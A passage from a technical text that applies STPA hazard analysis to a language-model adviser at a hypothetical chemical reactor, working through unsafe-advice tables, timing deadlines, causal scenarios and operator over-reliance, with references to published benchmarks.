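SC is the source controller and CA is the control action. T is the type, which here is either "provided" or "not provided" because timing is considered later. Co is the context, a set of variables, each with a value. In "the train door controller provides the open door command while the train is moving", the context is the variable "train motion" with the value "moving".

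The variables come from the hazards. For H-1 the analysts need to know whether the feed is on, whether the main cooling is working and whether the temperature is rising. Because one recommendation concerns the flow meter, they also need to know whether the meter is valid, meaning that it shows the true flow. These are four variables with two values each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 contexts. Each of the four recommendations can be present or absent in each context, so there are

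16 × 4 × 2 = 128

combinations to check. Thomas then asks of every action that the controller does provide whether it would be hazardous too early or too late, which adds another 16 × 4 × 2 = 128 checks.

A program can generate all the combinations, but it usually can't determine which ones lead to a hazard, because nobody has a complete model of the plant in early design. Thomas leaves that to the engineers, who only have to strike out the harmless combinations. He suggests that they also record why each of these is harmless, since a later change to the plant could make it dangerous. According to Thomas, "applied too long" was added to STPA's list of types in 2011, after the procedure had revealed hazardous actions that earlier analyses had missed.

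His larger example is a valve on the main steam line of a nuclear power plant. An operator closes the valve if a steam generator tube ruptures or if the feedwater pipe or steam line leaks. But closing it also removes some of the reactor's cooling, which other systems must then supply. The three faults and the state of the other cooling systems again give 16 contexts. In seven of them, at least one fault is present and the other cooling is inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous.

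After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas found that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven contexts for this valve. Existing controllers did not account for the other cooling systems and could close the valve at any rupture. Thomas's provisional answer was to leave it open if only the tube had ruptured, which contaminates the secondary loop but keeps as much cooling as possible. He aimed only to identify the question, so he wanted experts to review this answer.

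A program can also search for such conflicts. Write HP if providing an action in some context leads to a hazard, HNP if not providing it leads to one, and R if the controller is required to provide it. A safe set of requirements has to satisfy

HP ⇒ not R

HNP ⇒ R

in every context. If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no choice of R satisfies both, and the designers have to change something else.

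### Ten rows from the reactor's table

The table below shows part of the result for the constructed reactor. H-3 is a stop in production while temperature and cooling are normal. "None" means the recommendation, or its absence, leads to none of the listed hazards.

| | Cooling working | Temperature rising | Flow meter valid | Feed on | Recommendation | Hazard if given | Hazard if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
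| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | open the reserve cooling | none if in time, otherwise H-1 | H-1 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | open the reserve cooling | H-1 | none |
| 3 | no | yes | either | either | continue | H-1 | none |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | continue | none | none |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | continue | H-1, but none in start-up | none, but H-3 in start-up |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | disregard the flow meter | H-1 | none |
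| 7 | no | yes | no | yes | disregard the flow meter | none | H-1 |
| 8 | yes | no | no | yes | disregard the flow meter | none | H-3 |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | yes | stop the feed | H-3 | none |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | yes | stop the feed | none | H-1 |

In row 1, the strainer is clogged and opening the reserve cooling is correct. In row 2, the same recommendation is unsafe because the extra water cools a reactor that does not need it. The reaction slows down while the feed keeps running, so unreacted liquid collects in the tank and can all react at once when the tank warms up again. A team that assumed that cooling is always the cautious choice would miss this row.

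Row 3 covers four contexts because, with the cooling gone, "continue" is dangerous whatever the state of the meter and the feed. Even with the feed off, the liquids already in the tank keep reacting. The misplaced start-up procedure leads to this row, where continuing is wrong in any operating mode.

The advice about the flow meter depends on what the meter shows. In row 6, the case of the old maintenance note, the meter correctly shows that the water has stopped. In row 7, the water has also stopped but the meter shows a normal flow, so an operator who keeps trusting it may not open the reserve cooling. In row 8, the water is flowing but the meter shows no flow, so the operator could stop the feed unnecessarily.

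An operator who opened the reserve cooling line in time would not need to stop the feed, but the entry in row 10 remains because that safeguard may fail.

Row 5 is ambiguous because the table, like the adviser's inputs, omits the operating mode. The cooling works and the temperature is rising, which is expected during start-up but a sign of trouble in normal running, perhaps from too strong a feed. Without the remarks about start-up, the row would have H-1 on one side and H-3 on the other, and Thomas's search would report a conflict. Unlike the steam valve case, this is not a dilemma, because the right advice is clear once the mode is known. Adding the mode to the table would double the contexts to 32 and the checks to 256, before timing is considered.

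Thomas acknowledges that the procedure depends on the analysts to find the relevant variables and values. The team found the missing variable in row 5 only because someone remembered what a start-up looks like. An analyst who had seen the reactor only in normal operation would have entered H-1 and "none" and gone to the next row. Two values per variable can also be too few. With a half-blocked strainer, cooling is neither fully working nor fully failed, and a third value for that variable would raise the original 16 contexts to 24.

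Analysts can also use the finished table to check the control structure. Thomas points out that a controller's process model needs at least the variables that appear in its hazardous contexts. Three of the ten rows concern whether the flow meter is valid, and the adviser's best source for that is maintenance notes.

### A deadline for advice

Designers need a more precise condition than "too late". In Thomas's example, a robotic arm captures a space vehicle "too early", which he rewrites as capturing it while its thrusters are on. For the reactor's adviser, "too late" would similarly be replaced with a number of minutes.

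The temperature has to be under control before it passes 110 °C. Suppose that the operator needs 3 minutes to read the advice, check it and open the reserve line, and that the water then needs 4 minutes to take effect. Since the trip follows 10 minutes after the alarm, the latest time for the advice is

10 − 3 − 4 = 3 minutes after the alarm.

At 2 °C a minute, the temperature is then 96 °C. The operator opens the line at six minutes and 102 °C, and the cooling takes effect at ten minutes, just as the reactor reaches 110 °C. This leaves no margin, so the deadline in a real plant should be earlier. The third type of unsafe advice can now be stated exactly: the adviser gives "open the reserve cooling" more than 3 minutes after the alarm while the main cooling has failed and the temperature is rising [H-1].

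The deadline is very sensitive to the heating rate. The operator and the water together need 7 minutes, so at 2.5 °C a minute, when the whole interval is 8 minutes, the advice has to arrive within 1 minute. At about 2.9 °C a minute, no time is left for it. An increase in the heating rate of less than half therefore makes this advice useless, however quickly the model answers. Since a real runaway accelerates, a deadline based on the rate at the moment of the alarm would be too late.

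The operator also needs some of the three minutes for tasks other than getting the model's answer. Silencing other alarms and then typing a question may take half of that time, and a follow-up question takes more.

An adviser that misses the deadline should still give advice, because withholding the recommendation is also hazardous (row 1). Five minutes after the alarm, opening the reserve cooling is no longer enough by itself. The best remaining advice is probably to both stop the feed and open the reserve cooling, although the liquids already in the tank could still raise the temperature past the limit.

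### Rate and duration

An LLM can recommend the right action at the wrong speed. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, GPT-4o recommended moving a motor-driven stand-in for a control rod on a laboratory rig in 5% steps, with a 30-second hold after each. The rod had to go from fully inserted to about 66% inserted, which takes seven moves and three and a half minutes of holding.

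That sounds cautious, but whether it is depends on how fast the rig responds. When the researchers raised the heater power from 4,536 to 9,220 watts, the temperature took 280 seconds to come within 5% of its new steady value. If the rise is exponential, its time constant is 280 / ln 20, or about 93 seconds, and after 30 seconds only

1 − e^(−30/93) ≈ 28%

of a step's effect has appeared. An operator following the advice would make each move after seeing little more than a quarter of what the last one did, assuming that the rod's steps work through at the same pace as the heater's. After the final hold about a third of the total rise would still be to come. None of this endangered the rig, because the heaters were due to reach about 90 °C and their limit was 200 °C.

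The same pacing would be dangerous on the constructed reactor. Opening the reserve line from shut to fully open in 5% steps takes 20 moves, and with a 30-second hold for each, they use up the entire ten minutes. The recommendation would still count as "open the reserve cooling", and a reviewer might praise it as careful.

Leveson and Thomas include wrong parameter values in the second type, "given". They ask whether a control action's parameter could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. In their braking example, the automatic brakes can act at the right moment but brake too little, or brake one side more than the other and turn the aircraft. For the reactor, the simplest remedy is to split the entry into "open the reserve cooling fully at once" and "open it in steps". The second entry needs a limit on the total time.

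### Grouping free text

The table assumes four recommendations, but a language model can write an unlimited number of different texts. Where operators see only entries that an expert has approved, as with Honeywell's alarm guidance at Port Arthur, the list of recommendations already exists. When the model answers operators live, the analysts have to create that list by grouping the possible answers.

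A workable rule is to sort pieces of advice by what an operator who followed them would do at the console. "Bring in the standby water line" and "the jacket needs more flow than the main supply can give" would probably lead the operator to open the same valve, so both count as "open the reserve cooling". "Reduce the feed" and "stop the feed" are more alike in wording but leave the reactor in different states, so they need separate entries.

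Some advice won't match any entry on the list of actions. For example, the adviser might suggest adding a chemical that stops the reaction. The analysts can collect such answers under "other", but they can't assess "other" as a single entry because it contains unrelated actions. They have to read these answers and add an entry for any that would change what happens to the reactor. Each new entry requires 32 more checks, which is manageable for a while. The alternative is to make the adviser choose from a fixed list, as Alhazmi did in the simulated plant. This makes the list of actions complete by design, but it rules out unplanned suggestions, which may be one of the reasons for using a language model.

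Partial advice is fairly easy to handle. If an answer mentions the reserve cooling but not the feed, the analysts count one recommendation as given and the other as withheld, and look up both. This matters most after the deadline, when the reactor needs both actions.

Hedged advice is harder to assess. Given the answer "a short rise is normal, but you may want to consider the reserve cooling", one operator would wait and another would open the line. In the worst-case reading, the adviser has recommended both actions, so the analysts check both and mark the answer unsafe if either is unsafe. If they applied this rule strictly, they would mark almost every answer that expresses doubt as unsafe, and developers could satisfy the rule by making the adviser sound certain, which would be worse.

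A conditional answer avoids much of the difficulty. The advice "If the jacket flow is below normal, open the reserve cooling, otherwise continue" is right in both row 1 and row 4, provided that the meter is valid and the operator has time to check it. It fails when the meter is faulty, as in row 7, where the operator would read a normal flow and continue.

The opposite fault is misplaced certainty. The testbed paper prints one complete reply from GPT-4o, which recommends a rod position of "around 65.91%". The mechanism that moves the rod has a stated accuracy of ±5%, and the figure came from a simulation of the rig that overestimated the heating power by 6.6% in this case. GPT-4o repeated the figure to two decimal places. The five parts of an unsafe control action do not include confidence. Analysts can treat it as another parameter, which can be too high or too low for the evidence in the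 prompt, but they would need a better measure of it than the number of decimal places.

The printed reply also differs from the paper's description, which includes 5% steps and 30-second holds. The reply only recommends adjusting the rod gradually. The paper does not explain the difference, but the two versions may come from different runs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The testbed's developers set it to 0.3, a low value meant to keep answers consistent, but answers can still differ between runs.

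In the third step, the analysts judge what a recommendation would do to the reactor, so they can fill in the table without running the model. An unsafe recommendation gets the same entry whether the adviser produces it once in a thousand runs or every day. Deleting an entry because it didn't turn up in testing would be a mistake. An unsafe answer with a 3% chance of appearing on each run has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 independent runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That calculation assumes one fixed prompt, whereas every real alarm comes with different readings.

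Variation in the adviser's answers creates a new problem for the operator. An adviser that refreshes its answer every minute may recommend "continue" and then "open the reserve cooling" when nothing in the plant has changed. The table has an entry for each answer but none for the switch between them, and the switch could use up one of the operator's three minutes.

### From unsafe advice to unsafe operator actions

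The operator is also a controller, so the analysis needs a table of the operator's unsafe actions. Leveson and Thomas analyse people in the same way as software. In their example, a flight crew can switch off the automatic brake controller. The crew creates a hazard by leaving the controller on when the brakes behave abnormally, or by switching it off when the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs their anti-skid function.

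For the reactor, the analysts pair each item of unsafe advice with the operator action that could follow from it:

| Unsafe advice | Operator action that could follow | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| gives "continue" while the cooling has failed and the temperature is rising | does not open the reserve cooling | H-1 |
| gives "open the reserve cooling" more than 3 minutes after the alarm, with the cooling failed | opens it more than 6 minutes after the alarm | H-1 |
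| gives "open the reserve cooling" while the cooling works and the temperature is steady | opens it and overcools the reactor | H-1 |
| gives "disregard the flow meter" while it correctly shows no flow | does not open the reserve cooling | H-1 |
| withholds "disregard the flow meter" while it wrongly shows no flow | stops the feed for no reason | H-3 |

The type of error often changes between the two columns. In the first and fourth rows, the adviser's recommendation leads the operator to omit an action. In the last row, the adviser's silence leads the operator to take one. So a team can't produce the operator's table by copying the adviser's and changing the name. An incident report that records only "operator failed to open the reserve cooling" would leave out the advice that came before it.

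Some unsafe operator actions have no matching unsafe advice. An operator may stop the feed even though the adviser correctly recommended continuing, or may open the reserve line too late despite receiving the advice on time. These actions stay in the table as unpaired entries. The fourth step covers why an operator follows bad advice or rejects good advice.

### Unsafe combinations

During an upset, the adviser and the operator may both be working on the same problem at once, whereas pairing assumes that the adviser speaks and the operator responds. Two actions that are harmless separately can then be hazardous together. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) introduces an extension of STPA for this situation, called STPA-Teaming. It builds on a framework for describing how people and machines share control, from *Defining collaborative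 control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023). Analysts look for unsafe combinations of control actions, and in particular for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

The constructed reactor could have all of these:

- **Gap.** The operator waits for the adviser to recommend the reserve cooling. The adviser's prompt contains a note that the operator is dealing with the cooling alarm, so it recommends nothing, and the line stays shut [H-1].
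- **Overlap.** The operator opens the reserve line. The adviser has no record of this and recommends stopping the feed, which the operator also does. The temperature returns to normal with production stopped for no good reason [H-3].
- **Transfer.** The day operator accepts the advice to disregard the flow meter, and a technician repairs the meter that afternoon. The night operator takes over the instruction without learning of the repair [H-1].
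- **Mismatch.** The written rules give the operator the final decision, but the shift supervisor expects a justification for every departure from the advice. The operator treats "continue" as an order, while the adviser's designers counted on the operator to question it [H-1].

The first two would be hard to find in the separate tables because each controller's entry would list withholding or giving an action as hazardous in some context but would not include what the other controller was doing.

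The difficulty is the number of combinations. Four recommendations, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and three operator actions (opening the reserve line, stopping the feed and disregarding the meter) in 2³ = 8 ways. Over 16 contexts, that makes 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 cases, again before timing is considered. Kopeikin's procedure limits the number with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also allows software to do part of the work. Similarly, the reactor's team could first ask whether anyone acts to restore the cooling. With two possible answers in each of 16 contexts, there are 32 cases, and the team would need to examine who should have acted and when only in the hazardous ones.

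Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), applied it to an early design for laser links between aircraft and also found ways that poor coordination could cause the link to be lost. Both cases are encouraging, but neither involved an adviser, and the method is meant for controllers that share control of a physical process. The reactor's adviser cannot operate valves itself, so an overlap can only happen if the operator carries out both actions, which gives the operator a chance to notice it. A gap is more worrying here because it can happen without anyone acting.

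## Tracing unsafe advice to faults in the model and its data

In the fourth step of STPA, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which here are the ways unsafe advice could arise. The scenarios below start with row 3 of the constructed reactor's table, in which the adviser recommends "continue" while the main cooling has failed and the temperature is rising. In every scenario, the strainer has clogged during normal running, the alarm has just sounded at 90 °C, and nobody has tampered with anything.

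*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) explains a controller's actions by its feedback, its process model and its control algorithm. The adviser's feedback is the readings that the software puts into the prompt. Its process model is what the prompt and the language model's weights imply about the reactor, and its control algorithm is the way the language model turns the feedback and process model into an answer. Analysts can follow that path from the plant to the console and look for anything that would make the unsafe advice to "continue" seem correct.

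### Old readings and old procedures

Suppose the adviser receives alarms over a live link but takes its sensor readings from a copy of the plant's database that refreshes every ten minutes. After the cooling fails, the temperature takes five minutes to climb from 80 °C to the alarm threshold of 90 °C. If the last refresh came seven minutes before the alarm, the prompt combines a current alarm with a cooling flow reading from two minutes before the failure. That reading looks normal, which would justify ruling out a loss of cooling. The operator can still see the live value by checking their own screen.

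The procedure can also be out of date. Suppose revision 3 of the high-temperature procedure lets the operator wait eight minutes for the cooling to recover before opening the reserve line, and revision 4 cuts the wait to two. The water needs four minutes to take effect, so under revision 4 it works six minutes after the alarm, when the reactor is at 102 °C. Under revision 3 it would take twelve minutes, two minutes after the reactor passes 110 °C.

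A search by meaning hardly distinguishes the two revisions. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to the question. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, measured the effect with 100 questions about 34 technical documents that exist in several versions. Ordinary retrieval led to correct answers for 58% of the questions, and their own system, which keeps track of versions, reached 90%. They also built the test, so the gap may be smaller on other documents.

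Two current sources can also disagree. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant that GE Vernova, an energy equipment company, installed at two gas power plants whose data may not leave the site. After a trip, engineers use it to trace which conditions in the control logic could have caused the shutdown. The developers first used a model that reads images to map the logic from a 6,979-page PDF that engineers routinely exchanged. Only 51% of the connections that the model extracted matched the control system's own records. Labels in the PDF did not always match the internal signal names, connections that crossed a page break disappeared, and some conditions lost a "not".

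An answer based on that map could have cited the right page of the PDF and still been wrong. The developers then asked the controls engineers, who said the engineering software could export the logic directly, and the export loaded in under ten seconds.

Even the export needs careful handling. One block name, RUNG_1, appears in more than 150 places in a single controller, so the assistant asks the user which one to trace. The developers rebuild the whole map after every configuration change so that it never mixes records from different revisions. Similarly, if the constructed reactor's maintenance notes and control system numbered the flow meters differently, the adviser might report a healthy flow from another vessel's cooling line.

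### Genuine steps in the wrong situation

Documents list the possible reasons for an alarm, but plant readings are needed to show which one applies. Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025 in which the control logic suggested that a valve might not have followed its command. Archived readings confirmed that it had not, since the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97.

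The reactor's adviser has no reading that shows the operating mode, so when its search returns the start-up procedure, its best reply would be to ask whether the reactor is starting up.

*DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested how often ten models recognised that a procedure did not cover the situation. It turned 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer's maintenance documents into 1,676 scripted conversations between a technician and an assistant. In half of these, the technician raises something outside the flowchart, such as an unexplained scoring mark on a guide rail, and the assistant should recognise that no step applies. The models had the whole flowchart in the prompt, so retrieval errors could not have affected the results.

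The models invented a step in only 2.2 to 8.6% of these cases. Much more often, they chose a real step that did not apply, which Gil de Avalle and colleagues call forced mapping. The rate of forced mapping ranged from 15.7% for Llama 3.3 70B to 67.4% for Qwen3 30B. A gate that only checks whether a recommended step exists in the plant's procedures would not catch these errors.

Forced mapping was most common when the technician used words close to those of the procedure to describe a symptom for which the flowchart had no branch. This is worrying for the reactor, because an operator would describe a 90 °C alarm in much the same words during start-up and after a loss of cooling. Making the recognition of such cases the main task in the prompt helped only partly, as three of the better models still made forced mappings in 9.0 to 11.6% of them.

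After a mistake, the models named the correct next step at most 9.1% of the time, compared with at least 70.1% in conversations that stayed within the flowchart. That drop may overstate the problem, because a real operator would either follow the wrong step or object to it, and the scripted technician did neither. The test also used conversations written by a language model, and its two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, were not their makers' strongest.

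Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026), in *PS-HalluBench*, tested a simpler case, in which a question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. They asked ten models each of the benchmark's 200 questions about power systems once, without retrieval, tools or code. When a fact was missing, the models recognised this 41% of the time. The prompt did not encourage them to decline to answer, but a vendor could write one that does.

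### Calculations, limits and unfinished answers

Even if the prompt is current and complete and the model identifies the cooling failure, it still has to calculate the three-minute deadline for recommending the reserve cooling. A model that leaves out the four minutes the water needs would calculate a deadline of seven minutes and might recommend continuing for another five.

PS-HalluBench includes 40 questions that require a calculation or an optimal choice and 40 about which operating limits a network would violate. The ten models averaged 31% on the calculations and 21.75% on the limits. They averaged 39.35% across all 200 questions, but that average depends heavily on which models were tested. Six of the ten are small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and individual scores ranged from 18.5% to 73.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 60% on the calculations and 62.5% on the limits,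 though stronger models have come out since.

Those results are all for models working alone, whereas an adviser would have documents and tools. Chowdhury and colleagues ran two further experiments with GPT-5.4. In one, they gave the model verified data on which parts of a network are connected. In the other, the model proposed where to attach small generators, and a solver program evaluated each proposal by calculating the resulting voltages and losses.

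In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) compared Google's Gemma 4 31B with and without retrieval from seven government handbooks. They used 697 multiple-choice questions from 14 papers of a fundamentals exam that the US nuclear regulator set for reactor operators until 2021. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations.

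| Task | Model | Correct alone | Correct with help | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections (Chowdhury and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 97.5% | verified connection data |
| Placing generators (Chowdhury and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 20% | 70% | solver, five rounds |
| Operator exam (Hwang and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B | 51.9% | 64.6% | handbook sections |
| Operator exam (Hwang and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 79.8% | handbook passages |

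Help raised every score, but the gains varied widely. The connection data practically contained the answers. The solver could only evaluate the placements GPT-5.4 proposed. A simple ranking rule using the same solver found the best placement in 55% of cases within a fraction of a second.

A candidate needs 80% on a single paper to pass the exam. The fine-tuned model with retrieval reached that mark on 8 of the 14 papers, and without fine-tuning the model passed none. The exam leaves out emergency procedures and everything specific to one plant, which make up most of what an adviser must handle after an alarm.

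Using the solver also takes time. GPT-5.4 needed a median of 445 seconds for its five rounds with the solver, and a median of 193 seconds without it on the questions about limits. The reactor's adviser has 180 seconds to recommend the reserve cooling, so at either speed even a correct answer would be too late. The adviser might well be faster, though, because the benchmark problems are harder than the subtraction it has to do.

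A language model can also fail to use a tool it has been given. Fu and Gabriel first let a language model choose its own lookups in the map of the control logic. It made up to 31 lookups per question but occasionally answered without making any. They replaced this with fixed sequences of lookups for eight types of question. On 40 questions generated from templates, the average correctness score rose from 85% to 94%, although another language model marked the answers. In the power plants, the language model now only interprets some of the questions and explains the results.

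Finally, a model can be cut off before it finishes a correct answer. Software limits how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may produce, and hidden reasoning can count towards the limit. Chowdhury and colleagues found cut-off answers in trial runs with limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and none after they raised the limit to 16,384. Suppose the reactor's adviser is about to write "Continue while you check the jacket flow. If it is low, open the reserve cooling at once", but reaches its limit after the first sentence. The recommendation looks complete to the operator, but it is wrong because it omits what to do if the flow is low.

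The prompt can also lose text. Hwang and colleagues allowed 7,000 characters for the retrieved passages and cut the last one off wherever the limit fell. In a plant procedure, the cut could fall just before an exception. Fu and Gabriel's assistant also has fixed limits, which stop its tracing, but it records when it reaches them.

### A new model version

After the vendor replaces the model, an adviser that has handled a loss of cooling correctly for months may recommend continuing operation. Hwang and colleagues' results show how a higher overall score can hide a decline like this. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's overall exam score without retrieval from 51.9% to 75.6%, but its score on the 136 questions with a figure, often a piping diagram or system schematic, fell from 71.3% to 65.4%. The drop is only eight questions, so it could be chance. Still, the person who approves updates at the constructed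 plant sees only an overall score and would have no reason to look for such a decline.

A new model can also need different retrieval settings. The original Gemma did better with whole handbook sections than with fixed-length passages (64.6% against 62.3%), while the fine-tuned model did better with fixed-length passages (79.8% against 77.6%). Each fine-tuned model came from a single training run, so differences of two points aren't firm evidence, but they are enough reason to repeat the retrieval tests after a model update.

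The model's instructions can also change. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists as a hazard a "constitution" (the tool's governing rules) that differs between runs. For the reactor, this means giving version numbers to the vendor's standing instructions as well as to the model. Otherwise, two different answers to the same alarm could appear in the log under the same version.

### Causes in the training data and the layers

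The scenarios so far stop at the model's edge. An analyst might want to go further and find out why this model confuses start-up with a loss of cooling. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning and found that most of them covered only operation. By their table, just two also covered development. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds two things to the control structure:

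- **The model's life cycle.** The diagram includes data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. A developer's choice of training data or settings can then be an unsafe control action.
- **The model's layers.** The analysts divide the model into its successive stages of calculation and look for causes in each.

The published example of DeepSTPA is an automatic emergency brake controlled by a neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation. An ordinary STPA shows that the network may not provide the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA traces this failure to a developer who leaves a goal out of the training reward, and to an image-processing layer that examines the scene too coarsely to pick up detail.

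Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial in finding hazards and causes, and they rate DeepSTPA's cost as high. They are rating their own method, and a larger diagram nearly always produces more entries. The ratings don't show that the extra entries would have prevented an accident. Some entries, such as the coarse layer, also read more like causes than control actions.

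A plant usually can't inspect the layers of an outside vendor's model, so it can do little of the layer analysis for an adviser built on one. Even the vendor would struggle to write an entry like the one about the coarse layer. An engineer can say what an image-processing layer in the braking network is for, but no designer assigned a layer of a large language model to cooling failures.

The plant can do much more of the life-cycle analysis, because it runs part of the cycle itself. It approves updates, prepares the documents that the adviser searches, and can test the model on the plant's past alarms. The team can ask the vendor about the rest, such as what data went into fine-tuning and what changed in the last version. If the vendor won't answer, the team can at least record the cause as unexamined.

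Hwang and colleagues argue for models that a utility can run on its own workstation, partly because regulators require the ability to inspect the weights, training corpus and retrieval index in one place. With access to their own project's training data, the team found that for 108 questions, the model that wrote the worked explanations had received no separate list of answer options, because the options were still inside the question text. An outside customer would probably never learn of such a fault. However, the team could check only its own fine-tuning data, not the text on which Google originally trained Gemma.

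They also used test scores alone to find a gap in the training data. On one 2015 test paper, the original model scored 3.7 points below its average for that type of reactor, and the fine-tuned model with retrieval scored 11.3 points below its own average. If the paper were simply hard, both scores should have fallen by a similar amount, so the fine-tuning data probably lacked some of the paper's topics. A plant could run the same comparison on its own alarm questions if the vendor supplied both the original and fine-tuned models.

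### Why an error rate is not the probability of a hazard

In STPA, the hazard is the reactor being above 110 °C, and a wrong answer is only part of one route to it, so an error rate from one of these benchmarks is not the probability of an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that traditional methods define a hazard as a potential source of harm, typically from a failed component. On that definition, a wrong answer might count as a hazard, and its frequency as the frequency of the hazard.

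For row 3, the number of times per year that the reactor reaches this hazard because of the advice is roughly

*f* × *p* × *r*

Here *f* is the number of cooling failures per year, *p* is the probability that the adviser recommends continuing when the cooling has failed, and *r* is the probability that the operator relies on this advice and does not restore the cooling in time. With invented values of *f* = 2, *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.1 per year, or once in ten years.

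A benchmark can at best provide evidence about *p*, and none of these benchmarks measures it. Chowdhury and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult questions, and they count false alarms and missed violations alike as errors. On the reactor, a false alarm might reduce production, while a missed violation could lead to a runaway. Gil de Avalle and colleagues chose how often their technician would leave the flowchart, so their rates show what happens when an operator does this but not how often operators do it in a plant.

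Even a good estimate of *p* would not be enough, because the factors depend on each other. Suppose half of the cooling failures are obvious, and in those the adviser is never wrong and operators would follow bad advice 10% of the time. The other half are confusing. There the adviser is wrong 20% of the time, and operators follow bad advice 90% of the time. The averages are again *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, whose product is 0.05. The true figure is

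½ × (0 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09

per cooling failure, nearly twice as high. Situations that mislead the adviser will often mislead the operator as well, especially if both rely on the same old maintenance note.

A low error rate on a benchmark can also hide a cause of unsafe advice, because the benchmark checks answers only against the facts in the question. If the question contained the seven-minute-old flow reading, "continue" could well be the correct answer, and an adviser that scored 100% would give it.

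The error rates are still useful for comparing models and for deciding which scenarios to test first. To estimate *p*, the plant would need to run the adviser on recorded and simulated cooling failures, with the plant's own documents, software and time limits. Closed-loop tests like Alhazmi's come closer to this than question sets do, because the simulated plant responds to the model's actions.

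## Tracing unsafe actions to how operators use advice

The estimate for row 3 of the reactor's table used an invented value of 0.5 for *r*, the probability that the operator relies on the bad advice to continue and does not restore the cooling in time. Anyone who says "the operator decides" about a plant's adviser is in effect assuming that *r* is close to zero, and the analysts have to test that assumption.

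Operators formally decide whether to follow the advice even when they lack time or information. Their decision protects the reactor only if they suspect the advice, have another source of information, know what to do instead and still have time to do it. On the constructed reactor, they have three minutes to read the advice, check it and open the reserve line.

Operators can over-rely on advice by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by ignoring or rejecting it when it is right.

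### Why an unsafe action can look reasonable

STPA already gives a human controller a process model, but it offers analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do. Megan France (2017), in *Engineering for humans*, proposed an extension to fill this gap. Its purpose is to explain why an unsafe action could have seemed appropriate to the person who took it. For the reactor, the analysts would ask:

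1. How did the operator choose the action? The answer covers the operator's goals, which may conflict, and the alternatives the operator knew about. The choice may have come from habit, from a rule or from reasoning about how the reactor works, and time pressure can push people from reasoning towards habit.
2. What did the operator believe about the plant and about the automation?
3. How did the operator form those beliefs and update them? The right feedback may have been missing, or the operator may have overlooked or misread it.

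Beliefs about the automation are easy to overlook. Thomas (2020) gives a simplified account of an accident in which a pilot raised the aircraft's nose at low airspeed and the aircraft hit a sea wall. The pilot believed that the thrust was increasing, or would increase to match. A designer learns more from this belief than from calling the action "pilot error", because the belief leads to the question of what the cockpit showed about the thrust.

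Thomas (2018) uses a car's gear shifter to illustrate poor feedback. The US road safety regulator found that drivers could not easily see or feel which gear they had selected, which made unintended selections more likely. The Audi A8 had a similar shifter, but the car's software applied the parking brake if the driver got out. Audi's drivers could presumably still select the wrong gear, but their safety depended less on noticing the mistake.

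The conference paper *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applied the extension to the pilots' control of pitch during the stall of Air France flight 447. In her thesis, France used it to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. The reactor's team could similarly compare an adviser that displays a recommendation as soon as an alarm sounds with one that does so only when the operator asks. This kind of analysis can show how over-reliance might arise at the reactor, but it doesn't estimate frequencies, so it can't supply a value for *r*.

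### Four scenarios at the reactor

An operator can check wrong advice and still accept it. Suppose the strainer has clogged during normal running and the adviser recommends continuing, citing a passage from the start-up procedure. The operator opens the passage and finds the exact step. The console shows the passage without the procedure's title, so the operator doesn't notice that it applies only to start-up. The operator also assumes that the adviser has the correct operating mode, since it seems to have all the other information about the reactor. A forced mapping, in which the adviser cites a real step that doesn't apply, will often pass this kind of check. The jacket flow would have exposed the problem, as would the adviser's inferred operating mode if the console had displayed it. Asking the adviser whether it is sure would be a poor substitute for these checks, because the second answer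 relies on the same information as the first.

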